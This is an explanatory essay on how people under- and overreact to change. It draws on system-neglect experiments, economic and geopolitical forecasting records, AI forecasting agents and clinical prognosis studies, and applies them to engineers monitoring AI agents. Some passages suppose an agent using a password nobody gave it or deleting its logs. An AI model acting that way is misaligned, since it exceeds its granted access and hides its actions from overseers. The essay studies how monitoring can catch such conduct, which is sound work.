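System neglect makes people underreact when change is frequent and signals are clear, and overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy. If the first ball in a round is blue, the chance of a switch is 20% and the likelihood ratio is 9, the benchmark is 69%, but the fitted values give 38%. With a 2% chance and a ratio of 1.5, the benchmark is 3% and the fitted values give about 7%. The squeezed likelihood ratios resemble the underreaction to strong signals in the card experiments, where nothing could change, but the squeezed chance of a switch is a separate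 error.

The raw revisions show a less clear pattern. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations. They revised by 11.6 points instead of the benchmark's 23.1 where change was most frequent and signals were clearest, and by 2.2 points instead of 5.6 where change was rarest and signals were least clear. The shortfall in points is larger in the first case, as Massey and Wu predicted, but the shortfall as a share of the benchmark is larger in the second. Massey and Wu only predict which conditions produce relatively more underreaction, so people could underreact in every condition and still show system neglect.

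Their second experiment is more convincing because it kept the benchmark about the same in every condition, so careless answers that happen to fall on one side of the benchmark can't explain the result. With noisy bins and a 5% chance of a switch, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% probability that the switch has happened. With clearer bins (a ratio of 4) and a 15% chance, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also implies 41%. Only the first sequence looks like a change, so someone who focuses mainly on the balls will give it a higher probability. Across many such matched sequences, 29 of the 32 participants mostly erred in the direction that system neglect predicts.

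In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball instead of giving a probability. They should have switched to blue as soon as the blue bin became the more likely source. When change was rarest and signals were noisiest, they first predicted blue at an average benchmark of only 11%, roughly its value when the first two balls are both blue. They waited until it averaged 90% when change was most frequent and signals were clearest. The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates their slowness, because nobody could have switched at exactly 50% in rounds where a single blue ball can raise the benchmark from about 22% to 78%.

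Overall, these students changed their predictions 42% more often than the benchmark required, although people in the first experiment had revised their probabilities too little. Massey and Wu suggest that the results differ because people can adjust a percentage slightly but have to choose either red or blue. Calling in a colleague is also a yes-or-no choice, so an engineer might give too low a percentage for a risk and still be quick to call someone in over a noisy alert.

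### Later tests of system neglect

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the first experiment on 30 people while scanning their brains, and found the same pattern. How well a person allowed for the chance of a switch did not correlate significantly with how well they allowed for the clarity of the signals, and different brain networks tracked the two abilities. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest link, but someone who judges evidence well may not also have a good sense of how often things change.

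System neglect also appears when people forecast a quantity. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had people forecast demand from a series of past figures. Some surprises in such a series are temporary, like one unusually busy week, and some are permanent, like the arrival of a lasting group of customers. The best forecast follows a simple rule:

new forecast = old forecast + weight × (actual demand − old forecast)

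If every surprise is temporary, the best weight on the latest error is 0, so the forecaster should ignore it. The best weight approaches 1 as permanent changes dominate. *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) repeated two of the original conditions with 274 students at two universities.

| Condition | Best weight | Original study | Texas at Dallas | Michigan |
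| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All surprises temporary | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In both replications, the weights were somewhat closer to the best ones than in the original, but the errors were in the same directions. In the stable condition, forecasts also tended to drift back toward the long-run average, so part of each overreaction faded. Even so, Kremer and colleagues found that these biases reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones, so at least in this task, overreacting to noise did more harm than responding too slowly to real change.

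People's decisions depend on how much they fear a loss as well as on how likely they think it is. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* therefore combines system neglect with attitudes to risk in a model of how people set prices when the market may be about to change.

### Estimates that stay put and then jump

Other researchers have asked people to track a probability that keeps changing. A computer draws rings from a box, and after each draw the participant uses a slider to estimate the percentage of blue rings in the box. Gallistel and co-authors used this task in 2014, and Khaw, Stevens and Woodford used it in 2017. Both groups found that participants left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it by a large or small step. The participants' estimates were still often accurate.

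The true percentage in those two studies also changed in steps, so participants may have been following it. In *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, Ricci and Gallistel (2017) therefore made it vary smoothly, and participants' estimates still changed in steps. One explanation is that people hold a single hypothesis about the box until the evidence forces them to replace it. An engineer who did this would stay at "probably nothing" through several alerts and then suddenly become alarmed.

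Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, found that the steps depend on how the researchers set up the task. Ricci and Gallistel's result in the smooth, repeating condition had rested on four participants. The first attempt to reproduce it produced much less accurate estimates, and some people's estimates did not move in steps at all. Unlike the earlier participants, the new ones had not known that the contents of the box could change. Changing an estimate in the earlier studies also took more effort than repeating it, because participants had to move the mouse to the slider, drag it and return to a button instead of clicking once.

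Forsgren and colleagues varied both features in a second experiment, with 60 people and 2,000 draws each. In the easy version, the slider followed the mouse.

| Information and slider | Average error in percentage points | Average draws between changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning of change, easy slider | 28 | 8 |
| Warning of change, easy slider | 26 | 5 |
| No warning of change, awkward slider | 31 | 40 |
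| Warning of change, awkward slider | 16 | 10 |

People kept the same estimate longest when they had no warning that the box might change and found it a nuisance to enter a new figure. With a warning and an easy slider, they typically changed their estimates every few draws. Forsgren and colleagues think that people may track the evidence mentally after each draw but update the stated figure only when it seems worth the trouble. If so, estimates in an incident record may stay unchanged partly because the form is tedious to update, and they may lag further behind the evidence than the engineer's actual beliefs do.

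Oddly, the most accurate group had the awkward slider. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that participants who knew about the changes took the awkwardness as a hint that the changes would be slow, which they were. That explanation is a guess, but the benefit of the warning is clearer, since it cut the average error across both sliders from 30 points to 21.

Forsgren and colleagues also divided the errors by cause. Depending on the condition, 10.5% to 20.2% of the error came from estimates that trailed behind the true percentage, and another 5% to 33% came from changing the estimate too rarely. The rest, more than half in every condition, had other causes, so most of the error would have remained without the lag.

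### Slow change and sudden change

The ring experiments give little support to the common worry about a "boiling frog" effect, in which people get used to a slowly worsening situation because no single step looks alarming. In Forsgren and colleagues' first experiment, the true percentage rose and fell in a wave that repeated every 200 or 500 draws. The average error was 33 points with the faster wave and 25 with the slower one. Slower change was easier to track because it gave people more draws at each level. But they also had to respond after every draw, so they could hardly forget about the box, as people do with a problem that develops over months.

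The way a slow trend is charted can also affect how serious it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people 80 years of records from a fictional town. One group saw a chart of average winter temperatures, and the other saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The two trends were equally correlated with time. The lake group rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 in the temperature group. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperature data. The difference persisted with records from five real lakes, and when the temperature chart had a trend line.

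In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw lake charts reported a point where the pattern changed markedly, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The underlying trend in both was steady. Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian model designed to detect sudden changes also tended to treat a gradual shift in yes-or-no data as a new regime and a similar shift in temperatures as ordinary variation.

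People who saw a sudden change also rated the impact higher (7.6 compared with 6.7). That doesn't prove that seeing a sudden change raised the rating, since people who were already more worried may have been more likely to see one. There is also no correct rating, so the experiment can't show whether the temperature group underreacted or the lake group overreacted.

If the result carries over to monitoring, a dashboard that marks each day as above or below a limit will make a slow rise in odd behavior look more serious than a curve would. It may also make the rise look sudden and lead investigators to look for an event on a particular date when none occurred.

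### Which condition an AI system resembles

None of these experiments involved AI systems, so applying them to a frontier system (one of the most capable available) is an inference. The conditions around such a system probably vary. When nobody has altered the agent and most alerts have innocent explanations, change is rare and signals are noisy, so system neglect predicts that people will overreact and raise false alarms. A harmful change is more likely just after a company installs a new model or gives an agent new tools or permissions. If the agent then uses a password nobody gave it, the signal is also fairly clear, and system neglect predicts that people will underreact.

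The prediction is less definite for a clear sign in a system that rarely changes, because people who overestimate the chance of change and underestimate the strength of the sign make two errors that partly cancel. With Massey and Wu's fitted values, a first blue ball with a ratio of 9 and a 2% chance of a switch gives an estimate of about 16%, the same as the benchmark.

Massey and Wu's participants could see both numbers and still adjusted too little from one round to the next. An engineer has neither number and may not even know that another team updated the agent that afternoon. Listing recent changes at the top of every alert would supply some of the missing information, and Forsgren and colleagues' results suggest that even a general warning of change can help. The list would also show which earlier clean checks predate the latest change and so deserve less weight.

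Some agents will have had the fault from the start. The fixed-state benchmark applies in those cases, and a long clean record is reassuring only if the earlier checks could have detected the fault. For example, a hundred checks for stolen passwords provide almost no evidence about whether an agent deletes its logs.

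## Records of forecasters who revise repeatedly

Some forecasters repeatedly publish dated estimates of the same event until the outcome is known, which lets researchers apply the revision and movement tests. Unlike most incident reviews, these records include quiet years and false alarms.

In 1987, Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that successive revisions to nearly all of them tended to go in the same direction. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) quote his explanation that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly" in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, which examines how slowly forecasters respond to bad news before a recession.

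### Forecasts of recessions

An and colleagues followed forecasts of annual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a year as a recession if output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. The table shows how the average private-sector forecast did as each year approached and passed.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
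| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasters usually noticed something was wrong. By October of the year before each recession, they had cut their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but rarely by enough to predict a fall in output. In October of the recession year itself, they still expected growth in 35 cases.

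In October, these private forecasters were about six times as likely to predict a recession for the following year if one was coming as if it was not. Their forecasts of growth on the same date gave almost no reassurance, since 11% of those years became recessions anyway, compared with 12% of all years. Checking the International Monetary Fund's forecasts as well would not have helped much, because they missed nearly the same number of recessions and their errors had a correlation above 0.9 with the private forecasters' errors.

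Once alarmed, forecasters also predicted recessions that did not happen. According to a column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, forecasters late in the previous year had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09. By September 2009 they expected recessions in eight countries in 2010, and three of those happened.

The missed recessions alone do not prove that forecasters' risk estimates lagged. A forecaster who correctly saw a 30% chance of recession would normally still forecast growth, because growth was more likely. Examining only the cases that ended badly also makes sound estimates look slow.

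The revision test avoids this problem because it uses every year, good or bad. If forecasters cut a country's growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to cut it by about another third of a point between April and the next October. They could have made part of the second cut in April. The IMF's second cut tended to be about a fifth of a point.

An and colleagues found no clear correlation between successive revisions when they looked at recession years separately. They conclude that forecasters revise faster in recessions, but not fast enough to avoid large errors. The comparison is hard to interpret because it sorts the years by an outcome that nobody knew in April.

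Forecasters missed booms in much the same way as recessions. In December of a boom year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. Fear of the embarrassment of predicting a recession that never comes is one possible reason for the delay, but predicting a boom presumably carries less stigma. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information, or had models that cannot produce large swings, rather than lacking a reason to speak up, though they don't claim to have settled the question.

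### Slow groups and jumpy individuals

The private-sector forecasts in that study are averages, and an average can respond slowly even if the people in it do not. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed a test that helps to distinguish slow averages from slow individuals by checking whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it. If forecasters raise their inflation forecast and inflation then tends to come in even higher, they revised too little, and if it tends to come in below the new forecast, they revised too much.

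Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that when the average inflation forecast rose by one point, inflation exceeded the new forecast by 1.2 points on average, so the forecasters as a group had made less than half of the revision needed. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied the same test to 22 series of American forecasts, including those for output, housing and interest rates, and then repeated it on the individual forecasters.

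The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, though the result was statistically clear in only about half of them. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 series. For total output in current dollars, when the average forecast rose by one point, it was still 0.56 points too low, while an individual's forecast that rose by one point was 0.22 points too high. But individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the average forecast of federal spending overreacted.

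Random slips could produce some of the apparent overreaction. If a forecaster accidentally enters a number that is too high, the revision looks too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues therefore tested whether revisions to the forecast for one quarter predicted errors in the forecast for a different quarter, so that the same slip would not affect both the revision and the error, and they still found overreaction.

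Bordalo and colleagues' explanation is that forecasters see different news. Each one overreacts to the news they have seen, by about 50% on the paper's estimate, and does not react to news that only others have seen. In most quarters, fewer than 80% of forecasters revised in the same direction, which fits this explanation.

The engineer's incident shows how large the effect can be. Suppose four engineers each watch a different system, start at 1%, and see one independent alert with a likelihood ratio of 4. The benchmark for the four alerts combined is again 72%.

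| What the engineers do | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Each reads their own alert correctly | 3.9% |
| Each overreacts, reading the ratio of 4 as 8 | 7.5% |
| Each reads correctly and swaps alerts with one colleague | 13.9% |
| All four share everything and read it correctly | 72% |

In the second row, every engineer has overreacted, but the team's average is still about 64 percentage points too low. The rows also show how an average can produce the pattern Nordhaus found. If the engineers read their alerts correctly but share them gradually, the team has an information lag even though no engineer has an estimate lag. Its average then climbs from 3.9% to 13.9% to 72% without any new alerts.

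A team that asks everyone on the call for a percentage and averages the answers will get a poor estimate if its members have seen different things. It should ask what each person has seen before asking for a number. Averaging works better when everyone has the same evidence and their estimates differ because of random error. The team also needs to check whether any of the alerts overlap.

### Too much movement

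Geopolitical forecasters are more like the engineer than economists are, because they estimate the probability that something will happen. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. They could change their answers at any time.

Augenblick and Rabin found the excess movement of about 20% in data from this tournament, which covered 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. Of those forecasters, 64% moved their estimates too much. Moving too much also seems to be a lasting habit. Among people who gave more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless entries could also add movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the typical error would have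 to be about 13 points at an estimate of 50% to explain all of the excess, which they consider implausible.

They found much smaller errors in prices on the betting exchange Betfair, which moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much once very small trades were excluded. That average error may be small only because larger errors cancel out, since other research on Betfair found that prices moved too much early in matches and too little late on.

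A baseball website's algorithm adjusted its estimates of each team's chance of winning about 7% too little. It bases these estimates on how similar situations turned out over roughly the previous ten years. One possible cause is that the game has changed, and a lead now predicts the result better than it used to. Software that scores the risk of an AI incident from old cases could lag for the same reason.

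### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied which revision habits were associated with accuracy in the same tournament. Their sample was 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. On average, these people made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points with each revision.

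Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. They classified people by their habits on one half of the questions and scored them on the other half.

| Habit | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
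| Small, frequent revisions | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.432 |

The size and frequency of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others, but their final forecasts were more accurate. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Re-entering the same number took some effort but was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

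Telling an engineer to make small revisions because of this evidence would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the final forecasts by only 0.3% on average, although 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. So most people underreacted slightly, which made their forecasts only a little worse.

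This is compatible with the excess movement that Atanasov and colleagues also found in the same tournament, mainly among people who made large revisions. The recalculation concerns where a person ended up, while the movement test counts every change on the way, so a person can move too much overall and still stop short. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40% and then to 70%, and the event happens. Including the final jump to certainty, their movement is 0.43, well above the starting uncertainty of 0.25. Yet if each revision had been 30% larger, they would have finished at 76%, closer to the truth.

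An hour of training in how to find base rates and combine sources made forecasts 8% to 10% more accurate. Trained forecasters' revisions were also 12% smaller, though nobody had told them to make smaller ones. A team could probably get some of the same benefit by giving its engineers a good starting figure, such as the share of similar alerts that have proved serious.

The tournament's questions differ from an incident in ways that favor small revisions. Half of them stayed open for 81 days or more, and most of the news was subtle. Among the questions with a status quo, 77% ended with no change. Most also had a deadline, and the chance that something will happen by a deadline usually shrinks a little with each day that it doesn't. The essay *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) notes that sound forecasts on such questions often drift steadily in one direction. A forecaster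 could do well on many of them by regularly lowering the probability a little.

An incident that turns out to be serious is more like the other questions, where something changed or the deadline didn't matter. On those questions, the link between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong, and too weak to distinguish from chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of them, so the tournament provides little evidence either way about how best to revise estimates when the situation really is getting worse.

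The volunteers also chose their own questions, earned gift certificates for taking part rather than for accuracy, and never had to act on a forecast. An engineer who must decide within the hour whether to shut down a customer's system may revise differently. The engineer is also trying to work out what the agent has already done, whereas most of the volunteers' questions were about the future. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, people revised forecasts more than judgments of a hidden state. If that holds outside the laboratory, forecasting records will tend to understate how slowly people diagnose an incident.

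### Automated forecasters

Software that revises its estimates frequently can still lag behind the available information. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares the NBM, an automated American weather forecast that updates every hour, with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. When the two disagreed, the forecast moved toward the market about four times as far as the market moved toward the forecast. In Chicago, when the forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by only about 0.02°F in total around the time of publication. Traders apparently already knew most of what the new forecast contained. Anyone watching the market could partly predict the next revision, so the forecast was leaving out available information.

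Language models are harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave several models news sources and current market prices, then compared their forecasts with the market's for events that did happen. Most models stayed fairly close to the market but gave those events lower probabilities and avoided extreme figures. This resembles the caution of people in the poker-chip experiments, but the comparison can't show whether the models were too cautious overall because it covers only events that happened.

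Two other projects test the revisions themselves. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses forecasting questions to check whether a model's reasoning entrenches its initial view. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gives models information from after their training and compares their revisions with those of human forecasters. It doesn't grade the models on the outcome, because a model may be right to remain unsure while the question is still open.

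*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) records the probabilities that two AI agents assign as they research a question. Their forecasts generally improved between the first estimate and the last, but for one agent most of the gain came before the final quarter of the research. More confident forecasts were not always more accurate.

Some of the agents' revisions were far larger than those of the best human forecasters. One agent, asked whether a certain word would be spoken in a television episode, started at 4% because the word is uncommon. It later went to 94%, and the word was spoken. Another agent was asked whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a daily high of $189.33 and answered 98%, then discovered that only prices after the question's creation counted, and dropped to 58% and eventually 45%. The drop was reasonable because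 the agent had misunderstood what its main evidence proved. An engineer should be just as willing to abandon a high estimate at once on finding that an alert refers to activity from before the agent was switched on.

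## Prognosis and deteriorating patients

Unlike the tournament volunteers, doctors and nurses have to act on their forecasts, and they often revise an estimate daily as a patient gets worse. Studies of survival predictions record what clinicians believed, so they can show estimate lag, while studies of patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards mostly record what staff did and so are better evidence of action lag.

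### A single estimate of survival

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors in Chicago who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programs and asked how long the patient would live. They then compared predicted with actual survival for 343 doctors and 468 patients, who lived for a median of 24 days. They counted a prediction as accurate if actual survival was between 67% and 133% of predicted survival. 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, doctors predicted 5.3 times as long as the patient lived. The doctors gave these predictions to the researchers and not to the patients, so kindness toward the patient is an unlikely explanation.

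The factor of 5.3 overstates the typical error because it is an average of ratios, which a few extreme cases can inflate. A doctor who predicts 60 days for a patient who dies after two contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) reports that the median prediction in the same study was 77 days, about three times the median survival.

The low share of accurate predictions is also weaker evidence against the doctors than it seems, because nobody can predict a date of death precisely. Suppose a patient has the same chance of dying every day, and an ideal doctor knows that chance exactly and predicts the day by which half of such patients will have died. The table compares the Chicago doctors with this ideal doctor and with another who has the same knowledge but doubles every prediction.

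| | Accurate | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors in Chicago | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Ideal doctor | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| Ideal doctor who doubles every answer | 24% | 60% | 16% |

Real patients don't die at a constant rate, so the match in the last row is only suggestive. But it means steady optimism could explain most of the result without any failure to revise. A doctor who always doubles the right answer predicts 60 days when 30 remain and 10 days when five remain. Those estimates fall in the same proportion as the benchmark, so the doctor is too optimistic but does not underreact. A doctor who was once right and then missed the patient's decline could give the same estimates at referral, so one estimate per patient isn't enough to tell the two doctors apart.

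Christakis and Lamont suggest that attachment may impair doctors' judgment, because doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors. However, the figure they give is for errors of pessimism, whose odds rose by 12% with each year of acquaintance. Reluctance to admit that a familiar patient is dying would not obviously make doctors too pessimistic.

Clinicians are sometimes too pessimistic. In the systematic review, the median prediction was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. In one of the five, clinicians predicted a median of 25 days and the patients lived for 111. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists, for each patient, how long the longest-lived 10%, 50% and 90% of similar patients would survive. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of patients died sooner than the worst-case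 figure, which 90% were expected to outlive. These patients lived for a median of 12 months and had only just been referred, so the specialists were judging a much earlier stage of illness than the Chicago doctors.

### Repeated estimates as death approaches

Lag in estimates should be easier to see when the same clinicians estimate repeatedly. In *Temporal versus probabilistic approach to survival estimation* (Dev, Hui and colleagues, 2012), physicians in the palliative care units of two hospitals estimated every day how many days each of 306 cancer patients would live and how likely each was to be alive in 24 hours. *Longitudinal Temporal and Probabilistic Prediction of Survival in a Cohort of Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Perez-Cruz and colleagues, 2014), from the same group, tracked the accuracy of physicians and nurses through the last two weeks of life. Estimates in days were accurate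 only 10% to 40% of the time and did not improve as death approached. Probability estimates were accurate more often, but their accuracy fell near the end.

Much of this apparent lag follows from how the researchers scored the answers. An estimate in days counted as correct if it was within 33% of actual survival, so the accepted range was 8 to 16 days for a patient with 12 days left, but only 2 to 4 days for a patient with 3 days left. If the share of correct estimates stayed level while that range narrowed, the errors measured in days probably shrank too.

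A survival probability counted as right if it was at least 70% and the patient lived through the next 24 hours, or at most 30% and the patient died. Someone with no skill could therefore answer 90% for every patient every day and be right on each of the last 14 days of life except the final one. A well-judged answer of 60% for a very sick patient would count as wrong whether the patient lived or died. Hui, Kilgore and Nguyen (2011), in *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival*, also found probabilities more accurate than estimates of how many days patients had left, but acknowledge that the different criteria limit the comparison.

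Counting backward from death also has the same problem as incident reviews that cover only disasters, because it leaves out patients who looked just as ill as the dying but lived another month. A fairer method is to sort patients by what clinicians predicted and then see what happened to them. Higginson and Costantini did this with estimates that staff gave as a range, and found that clinicians were more reliable when they thought death was near. The ranges were right for 42% of all patients and for 70% of those whose range began below 14 days.

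*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. Doctors estimated their patients' chances of surviving for each of several periods. The table gives the doctors' average estimates and their Brier scores. The Brier score here is the squared error, which is half what the forecasting tournament's formula gives. The last column shows the calculated score for someone who gave every patient the average chance.

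| Period | Doctors' average estimate | Patients who survived | Doctors' Brier score | Score for giving everyone the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 95.5% | 97.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 7 days | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| 30 days | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| 60 days | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.245 |

On average, these doctors were slightly too pessimistic. Their scores were far better for one day than for 60, mostly because few patients die on any given day, which makes the one-day question easier. Their error was about a quarter lower than the last column's at 60 days, two fifths lower at a week and a third lower at one day. Stone and colleagues report an index of 98% for one day, but that figure matches a comparison with a forecast that gives every patient no chance of surviving, and such a forecast is very easy to beat.

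The same doctors also chose each patient's most likely period of survival. Of the 251 patients who died within a week, they had put only 94 in that category. Yet their average estimate of the risk of dying within a week was 16.8%, and 13.7% of patients did. Both can be true because a doctor who sees a 30% risk of death within a week will normally choose a longer period as the most likely. This is a reason for an incident team to record "30% likely to be serious" instead of "probably harmless", even though both may describe the same belief.

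Intensive care staff tend to err toward pessimism. In *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death*, Meadow, Pohlman and colleagues (2011) asked doctors and nurses every day whether each of 560 patients would die in the hospital or survive to go home. At least one person predicted death for 206 patients at some point, but only 107 of them (52%) died in the hospital. When everyone asked on a given day predicted death, 84% of those patients died.

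That is not necessarily overreaction either, because a person who answers "die" whenever the risk passes 50% will often be wrong, and during a long stay many people have many chances to give that answer at least once. Requiring agreement made predictions of death more reliable but missed more of the deaths, and it did not improve how well staff distinguished patients who died from those who survived overall. But *Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit*, in which physicians and nurses estimated survival several times during each stay, also found that they consistently tended to underestimate it. Physicians' estimates were about as accurate as APACHE II, a standard score for critically ill patients.

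The survival studies therefore don't establish that estimates generally lag behind warning signs. Researchers could look for such a lag by applying the revision test to daily records, including those of patients who recovered.

### When a leading diagnosis colors the next finding

Research on diagnosis gives a more specific reason to expect lag. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) studies *predecisional information distortion*, in which people judge new information in favor of the option already in the lead. In the usual method, a physician receives findings about a patient one at a time. After each one, the physician rates how strongly it supports one of two diagnoses over the other and says which diagnosis is now ahead. Researchers compare these ratings with those of people who judge the same findings without already favoring a diagnosis.

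Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has an 80% chance of heart failure and a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung. Three findings arrive that fit both diagnoses equally well, so the estimate for heart failure should stay at 80%. If the doctor reads each one as favoring heart failure by a factor of 1.5, the estimate rises to 93%. A fourth finding is four times as likely with a clot as with heart failure. The chance of heart failure should now be 50%, but the doctor's estimate falls only to 77%, or to 84% if the doctor also skews this finding toward heart failure by a factor of 1.5.

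The doctor has counted the first impression once as a starting probability and again inside each new finding. People in the poker-chip experiments revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little, whereas here evidence that should change nothing moves the estimate the wrong way. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis can therefore move further from the correct one as findings accumulate. Similarly, an engineer who has settled on a misconfigured script as the explanation might read an ordinary log entry as more evidence for it. Having someone rate each alert without knowing the favored explanation would reduce the problem.

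Researchers disagree more about what distortion consists of than about whether it occurs. A physician might exaggerate how well a finding fits the leading diagnosis or play down how well it fits the competing one. The usual method combines the two effects, while newer response scales measure them separately. Nurek and Kostopoulou warn, however, that a scale can alter the behavior it is meant to measure.

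A related error is *anchoring*, in which an early piece of information keeps too much influence on later judgments. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates the two biases by mechanism, describing anchoring as adjusting too little from a starting point, which need not change how someone searches for or evaluates later evidence. An anchor can also help, for instance when it is a well-founded base rate.

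Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor arrived, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure, either alongside the symptom or instead of it. Heart failure often causes breathlessness in such patients, but a clot in the lung can also cause it and needs different treatment. The figures below compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for age, medical history and several known risk factors.

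| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row matters most. If the nurse's note had been real evidence against a clot, fewer of the patients with the note should have turned out to have one. Given the statistical uncertainty, their risk could have been about a fifth lower, but doctors tested them about a third less often.

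The evidence on missed diagnoses is weaker. About 4,400 visits had the note, and before adjustment only 0.05% of them, or about two, led to a diagnosis in the department of a clot. Even without the note, doctors found only about a fifth of the eventual clots during the visit, so the wording of the entry can explain only a small part of the delay. Patients who told the nurse their problem was heart failure may have told the doctor the same, and the nurse may have known things the database does not record.

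Ly and colleagues observed which tests doctors ordered, not how likely the doctors thought a clot was. Still, an emergency doctor can order a clot test without anyone's permission, so a lower estimate of the risk explains the reduced testing more naturally than hesitation does. Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Similarly, an engineer going off shift could write "contacted an unfamiliar server at 9:40" instead of "network problem again".

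### How an early warning score adds up small abnormalities

On a hospital ward, the person who takes a patient's pulse often doesn't decide on treatment, and the readings may not look alarming individually. British hospitals combine them using NEWS2, a score that the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. Staff give each of seven measurements zero to three points, depending on how far it is from normal, and add up the points. Here is an invented patient on the day after an operation, with the points in brackets.

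| Measurement | 8 am | Noon | 4 pm | 5 pm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 20 (0) | 21 (2) | 23 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | No (0) | No (0) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 118 (0) | 112 (0) | 106 (1) |
| Pulse | 84 (0) | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 112 (2) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
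| Temperature (°C) | 37.4 (0) | 37.9 (0) | 38.2 (1) | 38.4 (1) |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

With a total of 2, a nurse should check the patient again within four to six hours. At 5, the nurse must ask for an urgent review and take readings at least hourly. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A single measurement that scores 3 also requires an urgent review, whatever the total. This patient reaches 7 without any measurement scoring 3, so someone who looked at each reading separately might not have called for help.

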